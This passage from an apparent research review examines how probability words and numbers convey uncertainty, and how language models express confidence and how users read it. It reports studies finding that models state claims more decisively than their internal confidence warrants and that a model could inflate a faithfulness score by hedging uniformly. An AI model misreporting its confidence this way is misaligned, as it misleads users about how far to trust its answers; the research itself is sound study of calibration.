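Mandel, Dhami, Tran and Irwin tested this kind of calculation in 2021 by asking people to average and multiply probabilities. People with better numerical skills gave more accurate and coherent answers among those who received numbers, but numerical skill made no detectable difference among those who received words. Individuals also translated the same words into different numbers within a short session, although the task had not changed, and this inconsistency limits how much skill at arithmetic can help.

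In both the American and the NATO lexicon experiments, people with weaker numerical skills were also worse at reading the terms as the lexicon defined them. Organizations sometimes defend words on the grounds that much of the public is bad with numbers, but these results don't support that defense. To use a lexicon, people have to find a word and its range, then keep the range in mind, which is arguably harder than reading "70%".

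### What words do better

A number can leave people unsure what the advisor recommends. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. For example, "The stock is unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy it, whereas "The stock has about a 20% chance of rising" is less clear as advice, because a 20% chance might be worth taking if the possible gain is big enough.

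This affects how people judge the advisor afterwards. In Collins and Mandel's first experiment, 258 people imagined acting on a financial advisor's forecast about whether a stock would rise substantially. They then learned the outcome and rated the advisor's accuracy, how much credit or blame the advisor deserved, and how much they would trust the advisor in future.

- When the advisor had given a low probability and the stock rose, "about a 20% chance" did less damage to the advisor's credibility than "unlikely".
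- When the advisor had given a low probability and the stock fell, "unlikely" earned more credit than "about a 20% chance".
- When the advisor had given a high probability, it made no clear difference whether the forecast was "likely" or "about a 70% chance".

Earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark suggested that numbers generally protect a forecaster's credibility, but those experiments covered only forecasts that turned out wrong. Collins and Mandel's results suggest that people were judging the advice a forecast implied. An advisor who says "unlikely" takes a clearer position than one who gives a number, and so gains more credibility when right and loses more when wrong.

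Credibility is still not a good measure of communication. Stocks with a 20% chance of rising should rise one time in five, so a single rise is weak evidence against the advisor. A format might also protect an advisor's reputation by making the forecast vaguer. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecasts and explicit arguments for the advice.

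### Showing how firm the estimate is

The width of a numerical range can show readers how precisely the advisor can estimate the probability. One of the two combined-format groups in the 2009 climate experiment saw narrow ranges, 5 points wide for "very likely" and 10 points wide for "likely". The lowest and highest values that each of these people gave for "very likely" were typically 11 points apart, compared with 23 points among people who saw the panel's full range.

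Labels for analytic confidence have a worse record, since the lexicon in Duke's experiments didn't improve how people interpreted them. A range such as "50–90%" shows that an estimate is imprecise without needing a second vocabulary, but it doesn't convey everything analysts mean by confidence. The advisor still needs a sentence to explain whether it lacks data, distrusts a source or expects better evidence soon.

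A range is also ambiguous, because the reader has to guess which part of it is most plausible. Dieckmann and colleagues found in 2017 that people tend to guess in line with their existing views. Someone who already fears an attack, for example, may treat "50–90%" as nearly 90%. In an earlier study, adding a best estimate to the range made people's interpretations more alike, so "about 70%, with a range of 50–90%" is safer than the range alone. Ho and colleagues point out that even "70%" can mean exactly, roughly or at least 70%. Adding "about" removes some of that doubt.

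A picture could carry the same information, for example a bar shaded from 50% to 90% with a line at 70%. None of the climate, American or NATO lexicon experiments tested one. Rapoport and colleagues' spinner experiment suggests that people can work with a probability they see as an area, but the spinner showed the chance itself. In a forecast, readers could take the shaded bar, like the bracketed range, either as the definition of a term or as the advisor's uncertainty about this particular event. A caption with the numbers would make clear which is meant, and readers wouldn't have to estimate the numbers by eye.

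### What an AI advisor could copy

A number or numerical range in the sentence conveys a probability with the least loss of information. Adding a probability word such as "likely" seems harmless if it fits the number, and some people may like it. People need a number if they have to calculate with the probability. Words are good enough when people only have to know which of a few clearly different possibilities is more likely. Words are also good at hinting at a recommendation, though it is better to state the recommendation openly.

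An AI advisor can adopt most of this without new research. It can put the number beside each important claim instead of relying on a table of definitions that half its readers will never open. It can also give a range for the particular claim, which human agencies have avoided partly because writing a new range every time is a lot of work. And it can phrase the forecast positively, give both ends of the range, and keep its advice in a separate sentence:

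"There is about a 70% chance that this is Condition A (my range is 60–80%). I would do the blood test before starting treatment."

The format can't make a 70% estimate accurate, and an invented range that makes the model look careful would be worse than no range. The experiments also mainly asked people what the writer meant, rather than what they themselves believed.

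## Do language models use probability words consistently?

Most chatbot answers don't state probabilities as numbers, so listeners have to infer them from words like "likely". They can do this only if the model uses each word for a definite level of confidence. Human advisors differ so much in how they use these words that a listener can't learn every advisor's habits. But a single model advises millions of people, so listeners could learn even an odd vocabulary if the model used it consistently.

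### How models define the words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions. It asked each model ten times per expression and compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's human benchmark.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. Some of that gap may come from the choice of benchmark, since the human average was 42% or 43% in the two more recent reviews mentioned earlier.

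Apart from the three fixed points, models tended to assign the expressions higher probabilities than people do. If a model follows its own definitions when it writes, readers will infer a lower probability than it meant, so a patient told that a side effect is "unlikely" may feel safer than the model's estimate justifies. There is only weak evidence that the upward shift is larger for negative words like this one than for positive words, although the paper's abstract stresses the negative ones. The shift was about 2 points larger for negative words on average, and the difference was no longer significant when models also had to explain their answers.

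Asking for explanations made most models' answers steadier but increased disagreement between models. It also caused some strange failures. In several trials, gpt-oss-20b estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt, and in one of them it put "almost certain" at 1%.

A model that can define a word may still not choose it at the right moment, so the researchers also tested both directions. They gave a model a number, asked for the phrase that fitted it best, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. The round-trip error is the distance between the first number and the last. Here are some of the averages:

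| Model | Average round-trip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 points |

A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points. Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse. A model that returns only k different numbers can't have an average error below 25/k. GPT-5.4 returned nine different numbers, so its minimum was 2.8 points, and its actual average error was 5.0.

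The best models therefore use probability words consistently. But the same model was both sender and receiver in this test, so it could get a perfect score while using definitions that nobody else shares.

### Why another paper finds a much larger difference

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared GPT-4o's phrases with average human readings and got much more alarming results:

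| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |

They had GPT-4o answer science questions while hedging with phrases from a list, checked which answers were right, and then searched for the value for each phrase that best predicted this. The search minimized the log penalty described earlier, plus a small penalty for giving very different values to similarly worded phrases. They never asked GPT-4o what the phrases meant, so its column estimates how often its answers were right when it used each phrase.

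Suppose a model and people both take "very likely" to mean 85%, and the model writes it whenever it is 85% confident but is right only 60% of the time. Asking the model to define the phrase would show perfect agreement with people, while Duan and colleagues' method would show a gap of 25 percentage points. That gap would come from the model's overconfidence, not from how it understands the phrase.

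The values also need some caution, since they come from one model and one set of questions. The lowest and highest are exactly 0 and 1, so the researchers may have rescaled them, as they did with other scores before measuring calibration. GPT-4o's value is also the same, 36%, for "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume", which suggests that some phrases had little data behind them.

Duan and colleagues' tests of prediction are more convincing. When they assigned each phrase the average value people give it, the phrases predicted better than chance which answers were right in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on math word problems, where the AUC was 0.41, meaning that its wrong answers tended to have slightly more confident phrases than its right ones. Fitting the values to GPT-4o's own record raised the AUC to about 0.6, which is still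 poor.

### Reading other people's uncertainty

An AI advisor often has to pass on someone else's uncertainty, for example when it summarizes a medical report. In 2024, Belem and colleagues tested how ten models, now old, interpret a speaker's uncertainty words. For statements that nobody could check, seven of the ten agreed with the crowd's readings more closely than the average participant did.

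The models did much worse when they already leaned toward treating the statement as true or false. As described earlier, they read the same phrase as a lower probability when it came with a false claim. In a repeat of the test with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models showed a gap of 6 to 17 points between true and false statements.

The paper gives an example from June 2024, when ChatGPT wrote headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called their finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main driver of climate change, but for the finding that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests possible link". The vaccination claim is false, so an editor might well prefer the cautious headline. But a reader who wanted to know how sure the scientists were would have received a mixture of their confidence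 and ChatGPT's.

Newer models may have overcome this. The 19-model test can't tell us, because it presented the words without any statement to believe or doubt.

### Does the wording follow the model's confidence?

A model can know what "likely" means and still write "It is Condition A" when it is 40% confident. Researchers use the term faithful calibration for a match between a model's wording and its internal confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured it in 16 models, using a score that Yona and others had introduced in 2024. It takes four steps:

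1. A judge model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The model being tested answers the same question 20 more times. Its internal confidence in a claim is the share of those answers that support it, and an answer that doesn't settle the matter counts as half.
3. The judge rates each claim's decisiveness, which is how certain it sounds, from 0 to 1.
4. The researchers average the distances between the two numbers and subtract the result from 1.

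faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model writes "This is an infection, probably Condition A", and the judge rates the two claims 1.0 and 0.7. The diagnosis is an infection in all 20 repeat answers (1.0), but Condition A in only 8 (0.4). The distances are 0 and 0.3, so the score is 0.85.

The judge's ratings correlated with people's ratings at about 0.67, which is good enough for comparing averages but not for trusting the score of a single answer.

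The score does not measure whether an answer is true, so a model that repeats the same false diagnosis 20 times and states it without hedging gets full marks. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes". They argue that faithful wording is a realistic goal because it depends only on the model's internal state, whereas separating true claims from false ones requires knowledge the model may not have.

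A model could instead decline to answer whenever it is unsure, but it would then withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71, which is typical for factual questions. The model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. It could give those answers and mark them as doubtful if it hedged faithfully.

### What counts as a good score?

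A model that is confident about nearly everything can get a high faithfulness score by always sounding certain. Liu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by internal confidence, average the scores within each group, and give every group equal weight. They call the result cMFG.

Some kinds of wording score above 0.5 even when they are unrelated to a model's confidence, although 0.5 is supposed to be the score for unrelated wording. A model that always sounds completely certain does score 0.5, because the gap between how confident it sounds and how confident it is averages 0.5 across the ten groups. The first five rows below are calculations for invented models whose answers fill all ten groups, and the last two are Liu and colleagues' results.

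| Wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| always matches internal confidence | 1.00 |
| always sounds 50% certain | 0.75 |
| always sounds 80% certain | 0.66 |
| always sounds 100% certain | 0.50 |
| sounds more certain the less confident it is (decisiveness = 1 − confidence) | 0.50 |
| 16 models with no instruction about uncertainty | 0.36–0.54 |
| the same models with the best simple instruction for each question set | 0.50–0.62 |

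Without instructions to express uncertainty, models often didn't hedge at all, and their decisiveness was close to 1 even when their confidence was very low. Adding those instructions raised the scores, but a model could raise its score just by sounding slightly less certain about everything. A model that always sounded 80% certain would have beaten all 16 models. Across the question sets, average decisiveness rose reliably with average confidence in only two models, so much of the improvement may have come from models sounding less certain across the board.

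*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It scored the individual steps of the reasoning, and most results were between 0.64 and 0.78. These can't be compared with the scores above, because the study changed the measure to cover only the range of confidence that a model shows. When that range is narrow, a model can score well without varying its wording. If its confidence were spread evenly between 60% and 80%, it could score 0.95 by always sounding 70% certain.

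Their before-and-after comparison is more informative. They compared two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with versions trained on long reasoning examples. On graduate-level science questions, the Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53, although one measure of its internal confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The Qwen model changed in the same direction. Both had picked up a hesitant style, full of self-questioning and corrections, without a drop in internal confidence.

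It is unclear how far this applies to other reasoning models. Yona and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such models expressed their confidence better than ordinary ones. Many users also read only the final answer, which may sound different from the reasoning. The result also depends on how researchers measure internal confidence. In Gani and colleagues' main experiments, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling.

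### Could a model have its own code?

Decisiveness ratings are based on how people usually interpret words. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident would score badly, but its readers could learn this habit and correctly understand how confident it was.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such a code in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence, again estimated by repeated sampling, over all the sentences containing it, regardless of what the phrase means to people.

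Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the confidence behind new sentences fairly well, with an average error of 8 to 16 points depending on the model. When the researchers applied the same averages to a different set of questions, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points, so a listener who had learned how it uses probability words on one subject could be badly misled on another.

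Different phrases also corresponded to similar levels of confidence. If a model's average confidence across its phrases were 80%, the standard deviation between phrases would be about 13 points for GPT-5 and 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models seemed to keep their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a phrase. When they left it out, the average rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, which suggests that the model reliably distinguished only between hedging and not hedging.

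GPT-5 was also one of the best models in the round-trip test, with an average error under 5 points. It can translate between numbers and words very consistently when asked, but the words it chooses when answering questions are a much less reliable guide to its confidence.

### When the model is given the probability

To choose the right word, a model has to detect its own confidence and then put it into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the second step. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as the chance of a flood or of cancer. Each model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

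Most models were consistent, usually choosing the same phrase when they saw the same input again, and GPT-5.4 always did. The paper's "calibration" score mainly measures how often stronger phrases go with higher numbers, and it deducts points for phrases the model never uses. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and the next best model, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.78. On certainty, no model scored above 0.40.

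Models did no better when the researchers gave them the two summary numbers directly, so the difficulty was probably in choosing words rather than working out the statistics.

However, the certainty results may underrate the models. For a risk near 50%, the standard deviation of the simulated estimates was about 7 points in the least certain predictions and 2 points in the most certain. Many people would call both "somewhat certain", and the models mostly chose moderate phrases of this kind. When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

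Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' likelihood phrases with published definitions. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and most of the other models were off by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point. This seems to conflict with the 19-model test, which implies that models' words will sound too weak to readers. The definitions may explain the conflict, because some came from the climate panel, which reserves "likely" for probabilities above 66%. A model that says "likely" at 60% overstates the likelihood by the panel's standard but not by most people's.

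### How much goes wrong before anyone reads the answer?

Suppose a model is 60% confident in a diagnosis and writes "very likely". People take that phrase to mean 84% on average, but the doctor reading it takes it to mean 75%, which is 15 points above the model's internal confidence. The model's choice of words added 24 points, and the doctor's unusual reading removed 9. A researcher who tried to close the gap by teaching the doctor the usual meaning of "very likely" would widen it to 24 points.

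For answers that a model is unsure about, the first part is probably the larger one. If the model states a claim without hedging when it is only 40% confident, the message is about 60 points too strong, and even a careful reader can't recover the missing doubt. Differences in definitions are small by comparison, at about 14 points for "possible" and less for the other expressions in the 19-model test. Developers can measure most of this without recruiting participants. The faithfulness score roughly approximates the average reader's interpretation, because the researchers chose a judge whose ratings resembled people's, but it doesn't measure how much individual readers differ.

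A model can avoid probability words by stating a number, but the number can still be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for numerical confidence on several kinds of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap was larger on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34% confidence and were right about 10% of the time. A listener who understood and believed the 34% figure would be about 24 points too confident.

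## What do users believe after reading a language model's answer?

Even a model that rarely hedges could convey doubt if its explanations sounded weaker when it was less sure. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether readers pick up on such differences. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models from 2023 and 2024 and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history. GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, gave short answers to trivia questions.

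### What ordinary explanations conveyed

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the models wrote when asked only to explain their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people's main error was overconfidence.

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their beliefs had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing (0.5), while the models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

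Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations didn't convey the models' uncertainty. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has chosen an answer may also write whatever text best fits that answer. The experiments didn't test either idea.

### Longer explanations are more convincing

Another 179 people read responses in nine styles. Each response began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones.

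With all three models, people believed "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" answers less and "not sure" answers least. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a stronger effect of wording in a simulated trivia task that used phrases without real model explanations. In that task, 4% of people relied on an answer introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be due to chance.

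But length also made people more confident. They believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than answers with no explanation. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. (Both are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" without regard to the model's confidence, which made the wording misleading about half the time.)

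A physicist might have found a mistake that these participants missed in a long physics explanation. The result therefore shows that length misleads people who can't check the reasoning, as most people can't when they ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, similarly found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

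### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, their rule was to say "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above that. They tested this by keeping only the already collected judgments where the wording happened to fit the rule, rather than by building a system that followed it.

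| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of people's beliefs, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of people's beliefs, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ECE of the model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE of people's beliefs, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE of people's beliefs, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

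Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap, a large effect for three stock phrases. It also narrowed the calibration gap. With GPT-4o mini, people ended up better calibrated than the model, which tended to be underconfident.

The researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on these same judgments, so the results in the table look somewhat better than they should. But the average over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5 was still better than the result for ordinary explanations, with an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20. They got similar improvements in a further experiment with 81 people, where the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure.

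The "not sure" explanations sometimes changed the argument as well as the tone. When GPT-3.5 was asked why it was not sure about a question on two colliding carts, it gave a reason against its own correct answer and then named a different option as the right one. Some of the fall in people's confidence may therefore have come from bad arguments rather than the hedge.

A simulation also can't show how people would respond to matched wording over time. In the experiment, "I am not sure" didn't indicate whether the answer was right. Users of a real system might learn that the phrase is informative and take it more seriously, or they might see it so often that they stop noticing it.

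### Why better beliefs didn't lead to better answers

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Matched wording gave them a better idea of when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't answer more questions correctly.

It makes sense for people who don't know the subject to accept the model's answer even when it is probably wrong. If the answer has a 40% chance of being right, the other three options average 20% each, so the model's answer is still the best guess. The model always chose the option to which it assigned the highest probability, which must be at least 25% when there are four options. As long as its probabilities are roughly right, someone with no knowledge of their own should never overrule it. Participants went along with the model 82% of the time, and they did worse than the model when they didn't.

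Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful when you can look it up, ask a specialist or put off the decision. Participants in the experiment couldn't do any of these.

### Hedges can prompt people to check

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople wouldn't know the answers to, using any source they liked. Three groups saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, four of which were right, and a fourth group had no AI. In one of the AI groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

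| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Final answer was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

Compared with the group that saw no hedges, the group that saw first-person hedges differed significantly on all four measures, and the group that saw impersonal hedges differed significantly on none. This is weak evidence that only first-person hedges affect users. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the system. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with hedged answers 14 points less often than with unhedged ones, a larger gap than the 6 points in the first-person group.

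Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the averages in the table imply that people accepted roughly 67% of the wrong answers without hedges and 52% with first-person hedges. In both groups, people accepted at least about 95% of the right answers. This fits Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis, in which they attribute the improvement to less reliance on wrong answers.

Random hedges probably helped people reject wrong answers in particular because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people said they searched the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But their accuracy was similar on both, at 76% and 74%, so the hedges seem to have made them more careful in general. The experiment therefore shows that expressing doubt can be useful, but not that people received any particular probability.

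The AI was right only half the time, and people without it did at least as well as everyone else. They also took less time, 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for those who saw unhedged answers. The AI mostly reduced how often people searched the internet. Nearly all of the people without AI searched, while only 19% of those who saw unhedged answers did.

### Marking the uncertain parts of an answer

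A long answer can contain some claims that are nearly certain and others that are little more than guesses. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested whether it helps to show people which are which. The experiment reused Kim and colleagues' measures and the same kind of medical question, with 192 participants and answers from GPT-4o mini. Again, four of the eight answers were right. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw one of these displays:

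- a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each
- the text of the answer, with red shading on words to which the model had assigned a low probability

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% for the group without a display. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading didn't help people tell them apart. People may have agreed more because most of the text had little or no shading and so looked safe. A word's probability also depends on how many other ways there are to phrase the same thing, so a false statement in standard wording can have very little shading.

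The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check its answers less. People who saw the diagram searched the web for about 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without a display. They also clicked fewer links, although the paper's text and tables give different figures for how many. Some participants seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One said the AI tool had already summarized "all key information".

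The single percentage had no clear effect on agreement or checking. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

These displays differed in more than how finely they divided the answer. The shading used token probabilities, while the other two used the model's self-reported percentages, and a diagram looks very different from a bar. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. That is fair for choosing a product's display, but it means we can't tell whether the level of detail caused the differences in results.

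The result for the single percentage seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that hedges reduce agreement. A bar beside the text may be easier to ignore than a hedge at the start of it. The 2026 participants were also more skeptical to begin with. Without any uncertainty display, they accepted 52% of the wrong answers, about the same as Kim and colleagues' participants did with first-person hedges. People may have learned since 2023 that chatbots make mistakes, and many participants said this was why they checked. But almost all the 2026 participants had a degree, and they had a search tool on the screen, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable.

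Other cues may help people spot wrong answers more than a confidence display does. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

People also seem to benefit from being told exactly what to doubt. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 participants long AI-written texts and allowed them five checks per text. One version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other listed specific doubtful points and explained what might be wrong with each. Participants spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error when they had the labels, compared with 0.13 when they had the list. They also judged more of the checked statements correctly with the list (72.5% compared with 62.5%), but with so few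 participants this difference could be due to chance. Some worried that the list would stop them from noticing errors that weren't on it, and one said that if an unmarked sentence contained a mistake, there was no way they would check it.

### What do people think "85% confident" means?

A percentage avoids the vagueness of words like "likely", but people still have to know what it is a percentage of. *When Should I Trust This?* reports interviews with eight American chatbot users, who saw mock-ups of a medical chat with confidence labels such as "85%". They had at least four ideas of what confidence meant. Suppose the label appears on a note that makes ten claims about a drug:

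| What a user might take "85%" to mean | What that would imply about the note |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that the answer is wrong |
| The share of the text that is accurate | One or two of the ten claims are wrong |
| How closely the text follows its source | The note could be a faithful copy of a bad source |
| The AI has already checked the answer | There is little need to check it again |

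Several of the eight interviewees switched between meanings during the conversation. All were between 16 and 29, so the interviews can't show how common each meaning is among users. But the differences matter, because someone who thinks the AI has already checked its answer has much less reason to check it.

People can also infer confidence when the model doesn't express any. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants saw several responses to the same question, such as whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. After getting the same answer ten times, one participant concluded that the model was "very confident" and might be using a reliable source. Another said they wouldn't even check Google. Researchers similarly estimate a model's internal confidence by sampling its answers repeatedly, and both inferences can mislead because a model can give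 the same wrong answer every time.

An advisor can prevent some of this confusion by naming the claim the number applies to. "There is an 85% chance that this is the right starting dose" is much less ambiguous than "Confidence: 85%".

### Small effects on first impressions

*When Should I Trust This?* also reports an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with a confidence indicator, with sources, with both or with neither.

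People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. If the ends of the scale stood for 0% and 100%, the difference would be about 4 percentage points. The numerical version of the indicator showed either 85% or 30%, so people who adopted those numbers would have differed by 55 points.

Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But in the experiment, participants initially trusted answers with percentages the least, slightly less than those with labels. The lower trust may be appropriate, because many of the answers were wrong and a good indicator should sometimes lower trust.

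The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when it was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong, and the differences between the types of indicator disappeared. This is mostly to be expected, since a probability is of little use once people know whether the answer is right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The researchers take this as a sign that people judge confident mistakes more harshly, but some of the difference may arise because people who saw high confidence started with more trust to lose.

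The effects may have been small because the participants had little reason to care. They saw one static screenshot and had no decision to make. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day could learn how often its "high confidence" answers are right, and might then pay more attention to the label.

In the same paper's survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information online or read the sources.

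### Do these results apply to current models and real decisions?

The finding that people overestimate models' accuracy may not hold for current models, because it depends on how often the answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, but 85% of the 5,000 questions the researchers chose them from. A reader who gave every answer an 80% chance of being right would be 17 points overconfident on the selected questions and 5 points underconfident on the full set. As models become more accurate, the same level of trust is less likely to be too high.

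The discrimination gap seems more likely to persist. It depends on whether the text signals which answers are doubtful, and the tests of newer models in the previous section suggest that their wording is still a poor guide to their confidence. The effect of length probably persists too, since it comes from how people read and not from what a particular model can do.

Hedges prevent fewer mistakes when models are more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, first-person hedges reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 percentage points. If only 5% were wrong, the same reduction would raise overall accuracy by less than one point. Random hedges would then hardly be worth the annoyance, so hedges would have to appear mainly on doubtful answers. Avoiding one mistake could still matter a great deal if it concerned a drug dose.

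Real decisions also differ from trivia in what people know and what they can do. A doctor who learns that the model is unsure can return to their own diagnosis or order a test, so better beliefs could improve their decisions in a way that they couldn't for Steyvers and colleagues' participants. The medical experiments described here don't show whether better beliefs improve doctors' decisions, because they tested laypeople on questions that weren't about a particular patient.

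Records of real conversations can't easily answer this question either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers in practice, points out that such records show what people say next but mostly not what they privately believe or later decide. If a user reads "I think it is Condition A" and closes the chat, the record doesn't show whether they were convinced or went on to call a doctor.

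## How far does an AI's advice change what people believe?

Most of the chatbot experiments recorded only what people thought after reading an answer, so they can't show how far the answer changed those beliefs. Several experiments have recorded beliefs both before and after the advice, and people often changed their beliefs less than the advice warranted, or not at all.

### A recommendation without a probability

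In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid had 377 people in the United States each judge 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants gave the probability that the person shown was over 21 when it was taken. An "AI Assistant" then told them either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could change their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

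This AI gave people a recommendation without the probability its software had calculated. It recommended "Over 21" whenever that probability was above 50%, so a face at 51% and a face at 99% got the same message. The experiment therefore shows only how people respond to a verdict with no stated uncertainty, and can't measure an interpretation gap.

On average, people moved 7 points toward the AI's recommendation. They didn't move at all in 78.6% of rounds, and 32 of the 377 never changed an answer. The size of the move depended on how sure they already were:

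- When people were nearly certain and the AI agreed, they stayed put. Those who started at 90% or more and read "Over 21" changed their answer by less than 1 point on average.
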